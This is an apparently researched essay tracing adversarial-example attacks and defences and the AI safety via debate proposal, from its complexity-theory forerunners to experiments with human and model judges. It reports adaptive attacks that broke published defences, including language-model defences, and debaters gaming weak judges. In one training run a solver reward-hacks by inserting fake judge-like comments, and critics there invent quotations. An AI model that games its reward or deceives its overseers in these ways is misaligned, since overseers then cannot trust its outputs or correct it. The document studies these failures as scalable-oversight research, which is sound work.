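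Šrndić and Laskov had learned this lesson by 2014, when they used the gradient attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all. Deep-learning researchers learned it on a larger scale. Defensive distillation, a well-known defence from 2016, made a network's output almost flat around each image, so gradient attacks stalled much as they had in Biggio's PDF experiments. In 2017 one group broke it with a substitute model and another with an attack that aimed for high confidence, both ideas that Biggio's group had used in 2013.

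Some tests were flawed in simpler ways. Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that reported 70% accuracy against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, which no classifier could label correctly 70% of the time, so the attack in the test must have been much too weak. In a 2025 talk, Biggio also listed programming errors, some in widely used attack software.

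Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who came to the subject from computer security, began testing published defences systematically. In 2017 they examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The following year, they and Anish Athalye tested the defences from one conference that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, excluding those with a mathematical proof. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini, Mądry and one other researcher tested thirteen more.

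| Year | Testers | Defences tested | Defences broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Carlini and Wagner | 10 | 10 |
| 2018 | Athalye, Carlini and Wagner | 9 | 7, one of them only partly |
| 2020 | Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | 13 |

These counts do not measure the failure rate of defences in general, because the testers chose most of the defences they tested. The 2018 sample is the most informative, since it included every defence of a certain type at one conference. Both defences that survived used adversarial training, and one was Mądry's. The 2020 result is in some ways the most discouraging, because the inventors already knew they should test adaptively and had tried to, but their attacks were not good enough.

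A proof avoids the problem because it covers every permitted change, not just the ones somebody thought of. According to Biggio, such proofs are feasible only in simple cases.

The same pattern has now appeared in language models. In October 2025 a group that included Carlini and Tramèr reported getting past twelve published defences by adapting its attacks to each one. The original papers on most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks. People had already been attacking language models by hand for years, in red teaming. Biggio says the security of language models is harder to evaluate than that of image classifiers, partly because there is no equally clear definition of what a language model should refuse to do. With images, an altered photograph of a school bus still shows a school bus, so everyone agrees when the classifier is wrong.

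### Lineage

Deep-learning researchers independently rediscovered adversarial examples, a weakness that spam researchers had described nine years earlier. Their first papers on the subject do not cite the older work. They had started from a different question and were puzzled by something the spam researchers already knew. The gradient attack on neural networks is better described as a parallel discovery, since the two groups published it within months of each other. Security researchers had called such attacks "evasion", a term that "adversarial examples" has largely replaced.

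Szegedy's and Goodfellow's groups arrived at adversarial training through their own experiments. Mądry's group then connected it to Wald's work and robust optimisation, crediting both fully, so the modern form descends from statistics and optimisation. It shows no visible influence from the minimax classifiers of 2006, although they were much closer to it in purpose.

Adaptive evaluation came to deep learning mainly through researchers such as Carlini and Wagner, who brought the habits of computer security with them. Carlini co-wrote all three re-evaluations of image defences and the one of language-model defences, so the later work grew directly out of the earlier work. Many of the people who built language-model defences had evidently not absorbed the results for image defences, although those papers were famous by then and only a few years old.

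## Debate and its forerunners in complexity theory

Tests of a defence against adversarial examples cover only the attacks that somebody tried. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, have worked since the 1980s on protocols with a stronger guarantee. In these protocols, a weak but honest party questions a powerful one that may lie, and the weak party's chance of being fooled stays small whatever the liar does. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems with a protocol of this family, in which two systems argue before a human judge. Complexity theorists had by then spent 30 years studying protocols in which rival provers argue before a weak referee, but the paper does not mention their work.

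### Questioning a single prover

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, and László Babai introduced a close variant the same year. The prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier is honest and can toss coins, but can do only quick computations.

Suppose a prover claims that two handbells sound different, and the verifier is tone-deaf. The verifier tosses a coin out of the prover's sight to choose a bell, rings it and asks which one it was. The prover can always answer correctly if the bells sound different, but can only guess if they sound the same, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the verifier can therefore be almost certain that the bells sound different, even though it cannot hear the difference itself.

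In Babai's variant, the prover also sees the verifier's coin tosses. The bell test would not work under this rule, but Goldwasser and Michael Sipser soon proved that the two kinds of interactive proof can establish essentially the same claims.

### What alternating moves can decide

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no questions into classes. P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, finding a seating plan for a large wedding that keeps feuding guests apart may take a long time, but checking a finished plan is quick. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. NP contains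 P, and PSPACE contains NP.

Games connect these classes. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns making moves about a question *q*, and a fast judge *H* looks at the moves and outputs 1 if Alice has won. Alice can force a win if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

Alice can force a win if she has a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a second move, and so on until she wins. A game with one move can decide the questions in NP, because Alice's move is the proof and the judge checks it. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE.

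One half of this result is easy to see. A computer can work out who wins by trying every line of play in turn. The number of lines may be enormous, but the computer needs little memory because it stores only the current one.

For the other half, we need a game that settles any computation that uses little memory. A computer with 50 bits of memory has 2<sup>50</sup> possible states, so it must stop or repeat itself within about a million billion steps. If Alice claims that the computation ends in "yes", she has to state what the memory holds halfway through. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, Alice states what the memory holds at its midpoint, and so on. After about 50 rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Walter Savitch used this kind of halving in 1970, and Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer published a general theory of alternating moves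 in 1981.

In a 1992 paper, Adi Shamir showed that interactive proofs with a single prover can also settle every question in PSPACE, a result written as IP = PSPACE.

### Two provers and a referee

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) traces the study of rival provers to a 1988 paper by Uriel Feige, Adi Shamir and Moshe Tennenholtz and a 1997 paper by Feige and Joe Kilian. In a refereed game, two powerful provers argue opposite sides before a weak referee. Feige and Kilian showed that such a referee can settle questions in PSPACE in fewer rounds than a standard interactive proof requires.

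In 2011 Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum turned this arrangement into refereed delegation, a practical way to check outsourced computing. A customer hires two servers to run the same program and assumes that at least one is honest, without knowing which. If their answers match, the customer accepts the result. Otherwise, the customer asks both for a short fingerprint of the program's state halfway through. If the fingerprints match, the servers first diverged in the second half, and if not, in the first. The customer then repeats the check on that half, and for a program of a million steps, about 20 rounds narrow the disagreement to a single step. The servers agree on the state before that step but not after it, so the customer runs the step to find out which server was dishonest.

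The honest server can win this dispute just by reporting what happened when it ran the program. Canetti and colleagues say that these protocols are simpler and much more efficient than those for a single untrusted prover. One is already used commercially, in an application where the provers are competing agents and the protocol gives them a financial reason to tell the truth.

### The 2018 proposal

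Irving, Christiano and Amodei, working at OpenAI, wanted to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. In their game, two agents see a question and each gives an answer, and the two answers may match. The agents then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents learn it by self-play. Once they have learned it, a user can take the first answer and skip the debate.

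Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob replies that Bali is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change sides with each statement. The agents don't list everything relevant to the choice, because each must answer the other's last point or lose. One short debate therefore follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments. If both agents are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game between strong Go players is evidence about the best opening move.

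The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that experiments must decide whether this is true in any particular setting. If it is, they hope that both agents will be honest at equilibrium and that self-play will find that equilibrium. They recognize that training might cycle, since two honest agents could forget how to expose lies, and one could then start lying and win for a while. They mention keeping a pool of old opponents, as the first AlphaGo did, but note that this doesn't always work and that later versions of AlphaGo did without it.

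They proved that, in an idealised version of the game, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The two-sentence proof cites a theorem from Sipser's textbook *Introduction to the Theory of Computation* that every question in PSPACE can take the form of the alternating formula above, and then has the debaters choose the values in the formula.

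Irving and colleagues use the same classes to compare training methods. Supervised learning, in which people supply the answers, corresponds to P. Reinforcement learning, in which people only have to recognise a good answer, corresponds to NP. Debate corresponds to PSPACE, so in principle the same human judge could supervise far more capable systems. They stress that this is only an analogy. The theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters with unlimited computing power.

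### Counting primes by halving

One of their examples can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 12 primes below 32, when there are 11. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob disputes the count for one half. Alice then splits that count in the same way, and so on.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
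|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | 12 | 11 | 6 + 6 | 16–31 |
| 16–31 | 6 | 5 | 3 + 3 | 24–31 |
| 24–31 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 | 24–27 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 26–27 |
| 26–27 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 27 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 27 is prime. The judge sees that 27 is 3 × 9, and Alice loses. If a total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, no matter how she splits it, so Bob can always follow the error down to a single number. If she had started with the true total, 11, and split it correctly, he would have found nothing to dispute.

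The judge only had to add pairs of small numbers and test one number for primality. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the game takes 100 rounds, while checking every number would take about 10<sup>30</sup> tests. Bob, however, has to know the true count in each half to tell which claimed count is wrong. This is easy for numbers below 32, but for numbers of up to 100 binary digits he would need something close to the unlimited computing power he has in the theorem.

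The same halving can settle a dispute about a long simulation if the simulation is deterministic. If each step is partly random, Alice can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the outcome is extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues left that problem open.

### The same game in refereed learning

Canetti and colleagues use almost the same procedure for a different purpose. Suppose a researcher has two models that predict how proteins interact, and wants to know which is more accurate. Finding the true answer for even one protein takes an expensive laboratory experiment. Two provers, who may each be promoting one of the models, can help the researcher choose with a single experiment. In the basic case, where each prediction is either right or wrong, the chosen model's error is, with high probability, at most slightly larger than the better model's.

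Their protocol relies on a tool called certifiable sum, which finds

$$s=\sum_{x\in\{0,1\}^d} t(x)$$

where *x* runs over all strings of *d* binary digits and the verifier can look up *t*(*x*) for one string at a time. One prover states the total and the sum over each half of the strings. The other prover names a half on which the first is lying, if there is one, and the first splits that half again. After *d* rounds, a single string is left, and the verifier looks up its value. The provers then swap roles. If *t*(*x*) is 1 for primes and 0 for other numbers, and *d* is 5, each of these two stages is the game in the table above.

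Canetti and colleagues mention AI debate among related work but describe both its methods and its goals as "very different from the ones here". The goals do differ, and most debates in ordinary language are not like a certifiable sum. But this part of their method is the same as the prime-counting game, with a general function in place of primes.

The 2018 debate paper and the 2026 paper probably both inherited halving from older complexity theory. Canetti was already using it in refereed delegation in 2011, and the 2026 paper says that it extends that line of work. The debate paper's use of halving could have come from any account of PSPACE. The likeness between the two methods therefore doesn't show that the 2026 paper took the game from the debate paper.

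### How its inventors arrived at debate

Irving and colleagues write that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification", an approach Christiano had developed earlier. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by breaking it into easier ones. To decide whether a bridge is safe, for example, the person might ask about the load, the steel and the ground. The AI system answers these subquestions, breaking them down further if necessary, and the person combines the answers. Training then teaches the system to give the combined answer directly.

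Amplification and debate both explore a tree of questions. In amplification, the person has to think of every subquestion that matters, while in debate an opponent looks for the branch most likely to contain a mistake. "AI safety via debate" (2018) points out that the two methods match two definitions of PSPACE, one based on repeatedly breaking problems into parts and the other on games.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving adds AlphaGo as a second source of the idea. He had been considering a system that explains its answers, with a second system to explain the explanations and perhaps a third to explain those, but the chain seemed to have no natural end. AlphaGo's success suggested a solution. If each system looked for flaws in what the previous one had said, the chain would become a zero-sum game, and machine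 learning had just proved very good at playing those.

Irving doesn't mention interactive proofs in the interview. The 2018 debate paper's reference list has Sipser's textbook, several papers on self-play and two on GANs, but nothing specifically on interactive proofs or refereed games. *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019), a set of slides from the month after the interview, cites IP = PSPACE and a similar theorem about several cooperating provers, but doesn't mention earlier work on rival provers before a referee. Irving therefore knew the main results on interactive proofs within about a year of the debate paper, and quite possibly before it, since Sipser's textbook covers them.

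### Why a human judge calls for two provers

The slides also explain why anyone should train two provers if one can already settle everything in PSPACE. Irving's objection to using one was that the proof of the single-prover theorem relies on unnatural mathematics that a trained system might handle badly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a stronger objection, from complexity theory papers of 1994. IP = PSPACE is no longer true in general when the computation has to consult a black box, whose answers anyone can observe but whose workings nobody can inspect.

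Shamir's proof turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). The verifier then tests these formulas on numbers that have no logical meaning, which helps expose a lying prover. For example, if *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, "and" gives 15 and "or" gives −7. The verifier needs the formula to run this test. A person judging whether a contract clause is fair has no formula, and can't work out how fair the clause would be if the truth value of some fact were 3.

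With two competing provers, the judge only has to answer ordinary questions, so debate still reaches PSPACE. A single prover may be enough in special cases. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives single-prover protocols for computations that query a black box and still give the right result when a small fraction of its answers are wrong, and for computations whose black box follows a simple algebraic formula. The paper is motivated by the concern that debate needs two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic.

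Brown-Cohen and colleagues also dropped the assumption that honest debaters have unlimited computing power. They took their model from doubly-efficient interactive proofs, which complexity theorists had developed for checking outsourced computations. In these proofs, the honest prover does little more work than the task requires, and the verifier does far less. In their version of debate, one system writes out its whole argument, the other points to a faulty step, and a person checks only that step. The amount of human judgement needed does not grow with the length of the argument, so a few questions to a person could settle a dispute over a contract of any length. The honest side wins even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. An extended version allows for human judgements that are partly random, and the group checked that version's main theorem with the proof assistant Lean.

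*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit of *s* logic gates can answer a question, a judge can settle a debate about it by reading at most log<sub>2</sub> *s* + 3 bits, which is no more than 23 bits for a million gates. Mario Szegedy, a co-author, helped prove in the 1990s that a verifier can check a suitably written proof by reading only a few bits of it.

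### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Doubly-efficient debate works only if the honest system can write out a complete argument that a person could in principle check. The 2018 version was more ambitious because the debaters had to expand only the disputed part of the argument. Researchers found a serious problem with that version.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that OpenAI ran with human debaters in 2019, on physics puzzles that the judges couldn't solve. Liars at first got away with vague statements, which they reinterpreted when challenged. The team responded by letting debaters cross-examine several copies of their opponent that could not communicate with each other, much as police question suspects separately. In theory, this takes debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential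 time. The theorem on cooperating provers in Irving's slides reaches the same class and also depends on questioning the provers separately. The team credits the idea to a conversation with a colleague, Chelsea Voss.

The next and harder problem, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem, was that a liar could make a large, complicated argument with a flaw that neither debater could find. The honest debater might be sure that the argument was wrong somewhere, but under the rules it stands unless the opponent can show a flaw. Irving's slides from April 2019 describe a simpler form, in which Alice says that there are no black swans, because otherwise Bob would have found one. How good this evidence is depends on how good Bob is at finding swans.

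*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example from number theory. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't give him its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he has no practical way to find out which. If he guesses, Alice divides that range into ten, and he has to guess again. For a number of 2,048 binary digits, this takes about 300 rounds, and Bob will almost certainly end up disputing a true claim.

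An honest server in refereed delegation never has this difficulty, because both servers run the same program and the honest one can compare the liar's account with its own at every point. Bob can't do that, because he could never carry out Alice's argument himself.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates the probability that each of Alice's claims is true, so he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice chooses one claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They then debate that claim in the same way. Alice scores only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and her score is proportional to the size of the error. If exactly one of the ten claims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, so he is off by ten percentage points. If she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, the error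 shrinks to about one point, and she gains almost nothing.

Bob can do this with computing power comparable to Alice's, as long as each argument has only a few parts. The bound on his work contains the factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of claims in each round. For ten claims, this factor is about a billion. A dishonest Bob can defeat some arguments by giving slightly low probabilities to many true claims, so Alice is sure to win only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in these probabilities. If a correct claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it.

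The first public version of this work defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and co-authored the July 2026 revision. According to the revision, the corrected condition matches fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists were already using to study how many questions an algorithm has to ask.

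That connection led to a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or dispute one of her claims, which he picks at random with suitable probabilities.

Suppose Alice argues that most of 99 studies support a treatment, and says that 66 of them do. If most don't, at most 49 studies support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Checking one claim at random finds a false one at least about 26% of the time, and ten checks find one about 95% of the time. If she instead says that 50 studies support it, a single false claim could overturn the majority, and a random check might find it only 2% of the time. Bob can then object that the argument is too sensitive. He can make the same objection to the ten ranges of factors, because one false claim there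 ruins the argument. This lets him win without finding a factor, but it also means that an honest Alice defending a real prime needs a less sensitive argument.

Debate saves more checking when an argument has more layers. If each study rests on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more, a full check would cover 970,299 claims. If all the arguments are as sturdy as the one with 66 studies, 300 random debates would expose a lie more than 99% of the time.

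In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee holds only on average. But the new protocol covers the same class of problems. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and observing the answers. Progress on fragile arguments would therefore require some knowledge of how people reach their judgements. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

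### Lineage

The 2018 theorem came from complexity theory through a textbook that the paper cites. Li and colleagues write that the idea of powerful provers convincing a polynomial-time verifier was "already present" in the 1981 work on alternating moves. The training method came instead from amplification and AlphaGo's self-play. Irving credits both, so there is little reason to doubt this origin.

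Irving, Christiano and Amodei probably rediscovered the refereed game independently. Their 2018 paper does not cite the earlier work, though this alone is weak evidence, especially as Irving knew the neighbouring theory. The paper also leaves out the earlier results. It gives its debaters unlimited computing power and leaves more realistic models to future work, although refereed delegation had dealt with provers of limited power seven years earlier. If they had had refereed delegation in mind, they would have had good reason to mention it.

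From 2023 onwards, work on debate explicitly acknowledges its sources in complexity theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite Feige and Kilian and name doubly-efficient proofs as their model, and the paper on prover-estimator debate also cites Chandra's 1981 work and Canetti's work on refereed delegation. The later theory of debate therefore descends from the older literature, and complexity theorists now write much of the new work.

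## What experiments on debate found, and two methods with one name

The theorems about debate assume a judge who makes no mistakes, so only experiments can show whether debate helps real judges, who do make them. Irving and colleagues reported a first experiment in 2018, and others have since tested debate on people and on language models. Debate has helped most when the debaters had evidence that the judge could not see but could trust, a condition that economists had studied decades earlier.

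### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

In the 2018 experiment, two programs see a handwritten digit that is hidden from the judge. Each names a digit, and one of them has to name a wrong one. They then take turns showing the judge one pixel from the pen strokes. They can choose misleading pixels but cannot alter them. After six pixels, the judge, a small neural network, picks the named digit it rates as more likely.

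Irving and colleagues first trained the judge on random pixels, and it identified 59.4% of digits from six of them. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the corresponding figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Comparing two digits instead of ten did not necessarily make the judge's task easier, because the liar could try all nine wrong digits and won if any of them fooled the judge.

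The debaters had to name their digits before showing any pixels. Without this rule, the liar won whenever the judge chose any wrong digit, and accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%. Suppose the image shows a 0 and the liar has claimed a 1. The honest debater can show pixels from the far left and right of the ring, where a 1 has none. A liar with no fixed claim could then steer the judge towards a 6 or an 8. Alice's stated totals in the prime-counting game serve the same purpose, because they commit her to one claim that Bob can test.

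Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. The debaters could show only pixels from the strokes, so an honest debater couldn't prove that a 5 was not an 8 by pointing to the gap where an 8 would have ink.

These debaters chose their pixels without any training, by Monte Carlo tree search with a selection rule from AlphaGo Zero and full access to the judge. The experiment therefore tested nearly perfect play, not whether training would lead to it. It also compared debate only with random pixels. A single honest helper would presumably have beaten them too, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from having an opponent.

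### Stories the judge could not read

Debates between people went less well at first. In OpenAI's 2019 trials, Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when able, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long text to write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not help judges who had not read the whole text. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments and again found no benefit.

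*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported the first clear success with people. It hid the text from the judge and recruited debaters from New York University's debate team. Its baseline was consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer. That answer is right only half the time, and the judge does not know when. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. They were also more accurate when the debaters were skilled humans rather than AIs, but less accurate when the consultants were skilled.

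*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the design with language models as debaters. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story it could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation that matched its text. The debate ran for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument.

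| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive, for example by having them write up to 16 versions of an argument and using another model to pick the most convincing. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This is some of the best evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

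The model judge's low consultancy score is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that this judge agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time. If a judge does that regardless of the facts, it is right 90% of the time when the consultant is right and 10% when the consultant is wrong, which averages to 50% if the consultant is right half the time. The human judges were less gullible, and debate's lead over consultancy was 10 points for them, compared with 22 for the model judge.

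### When nothing is hidden

A judge overseeing a very capable AI system may have all the relevant documents and still be unable to work out the answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this situation as well as the one where the judge cannot see the text, using weaker models to judge stronger ones on nine sets of questions. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. It was clearly better than having the judge answer alone only when the judge could not see the text. On subjects such as mathematics and logic, where nothing was hidden, it had little or no advantage over the judge alone.

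They also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, as a system in real use would. The judge was then just as likely to believe the consultant when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. With an opponent present, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers, though it also doubted slightly more of the right ones.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps with visible problems. One model solved a programming problem or a grid puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the critic raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points, and in the other two it made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just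 summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument added nothing, and the critic was free to agree, so the method was closer to a second opinion than to a contest.

People may benefit from debate even when no text is hidden. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technical subjects. They recruited 507 people across five experiments and arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group had more room to improve because it started below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. It ended not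 far above 50%, and only nine points above the consultancy group.

Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79%, though chance might explain the fall.

### Training debaters to win

Most of these studies prompted trained models to debate, whereas the 2018 proposal was to train the debaters by self-play. Prompting studies test whether a judge's verdicts are accurate enough to serve as rewards, but they can't show what a debater learns from those rewards over many thousands of games.

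In 2023, the AI company Anthropic reported early work in which it trained debaters by self-play and trained the judge on questions with known answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a project led by Samuel Arnesen, used the same approach with stories the judge could not read. The judge became more accurate as the debaters learned to win more often. According to Michael, who worked on the project, debate was the only method tested that showed this effect clearly.

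Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied a harder case, competition mathematics with nothing hidden. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the rewards. One Gemini model plays both sides, writing a solution as the solver and attacking it as the critic. A smaller model, which does not learn, votes eight times on whether the solution is right. If six votes go to the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, not for training.

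Without a critic, the solver soon learned to win votes without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began to insert comments made to look like the judge's own, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the solver did not develop these tricks, and its accuracy did not fall during training.

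| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who has read a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The two-point gain is small and closes about 45% of the gap to training on the true answers. The lack of a later decline probably matters more, because on tasks where nobody knows the answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

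The critic was sometimes dishonest, however. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the team limited their length. The team instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned during training to quibble instead. When the team weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations. Kenton and colleagues think training by debate will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also cite a parallel project by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver improved while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

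Researchers still disagree about whether the critic has to learn. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment used a stand-in for training that takes less compute, sampling many solutions and critiques and favouring the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but selecting better critiques had no measurable effect. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible, because choosing the best of ten or twenty attempts puts far less pressure on a fixed critic than a long training run, in which the solver has time to learn how the critic behaves.

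Self-play, which debate took from games, has worked modestly well, without the clear cycling that Irving and colleagues had feared. Experiments have hardly tested the idea that debate took from proofs, in which the debaters narrow their dispute to one step that the judge can check. In the 2026 training runs, the judge instead had to decide whether the final answer was right, and might have to solve the problem to do so.

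### The other debate

In 2023 Du and colleagues introduced a method, now usually called multi-agent debate, for improving language models' answers. *ARLArena* (2026) describes a typical version. Several copies of a model answer a question separately. If more than half agree, their answer is final. Otherwise, each copy sees the others' answers and reasoning and answers again, until a majority agrees or they reach the round limit.

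Suppose we ask three copies of a model how many handshakes there are if nine people all shake hands with one another. They answer 36, 72 and 45. The second copy counted every handshake twice. After processing the first copy's reasoning, it corrects the error and changes its answer to 36. Two of the three now agree, so the method returns 36, the correct answer.

Multi-agent debate used no judge, because the final answer was decided by counting the copies' answers. The copies also had no opposed rewards. Nobody was training them, so a copy gained nothing by being right and lost nothing by giving way. The method depends on copies changing their answers, but under the 2018 rules a debater that abandons its argument loses.

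Much of this method's success may come from taking a majority vote. If five independent answers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time without any discussion. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. Discussion can add to that gain only if more copies switch from wrong answers to right ones than from right to wrong.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) measured the effects of voting and discussion separately and found that voting accounted for most of the improvement. Over seven tests, voting alone raised a small Qwen model's average score from 72.0% to 76.9% and a second model's from 62.0% to 72.4%. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found that discussion was only slightly better than voting, and that many of the gains and losses cancelled out. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) builds on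 such results by telling every copy of the model which answer led the previous round.

Carro and colleagues used both kinds of debate in one study. Two models argued a question, and a panel of model judges then discussed it. When all the judges were copies of the same model, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. The opposite was true when the judges were different models.

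The shared name has caused confusion. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) lists Khan's experiment under multi-agent debate, although the experiment had two assigned opponents and a judge. Elasky and colleagues distinguish the two methods. The finding that debate barely beats voting concerns Du's method and is not evidence against the 2018 proposal.

### What economists expected

In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied interested parties who can withhold facts but cannot make them up. When two such parties want opposite decisions, any fact that hurts one helps the other, so one of them has a reason to disclose it even if the person deciding does not know what to ask.

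Debate has produced its largest gains under these conditions. The debaters in the pixel experiment could not alter a pixel, and Khan's software exposed invented quotations. When the judge can already see the whole problem, the debaters have nothing left to disclose. The judge needs help with reasoning, which the economists' argument does not cover. The argument also assumes that nobody can forge evidence, which is false if a critic can invent quotations without being caught.

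*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) notes that competition increases disclosure in some economic models and reduces it in others. The paper studies a setting where parties decide in advance how much the evidence will reveal, and one party's gain is the other's loss. Either can choose to reveal everything, so in equilibrium each does exactly as well as if everything were revealed, but this doesn't guarantee full disclosure.

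Suppose a judge starts out 60% sure that answer A is right. If the judge picks the more likely answer, A's advocate is certain to win when both sides stay silent. Full disclosure would give B's advocate a 40% chance of winning, so B's advocate discloses. If instead each advocate's reward is the judge's confidence in its answer, A's advocate gets 0.6 when both stay silent. Full disclosure gives it a 60% chance of 1 and a 40% chance of 0, which also averages 0.6. Neither side gains by speaking, so both may stay silent. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) cites a theorem that competition always leads to full disclosure if the rewards are "globally nonlinear", a condition that excludes cases like the second one.

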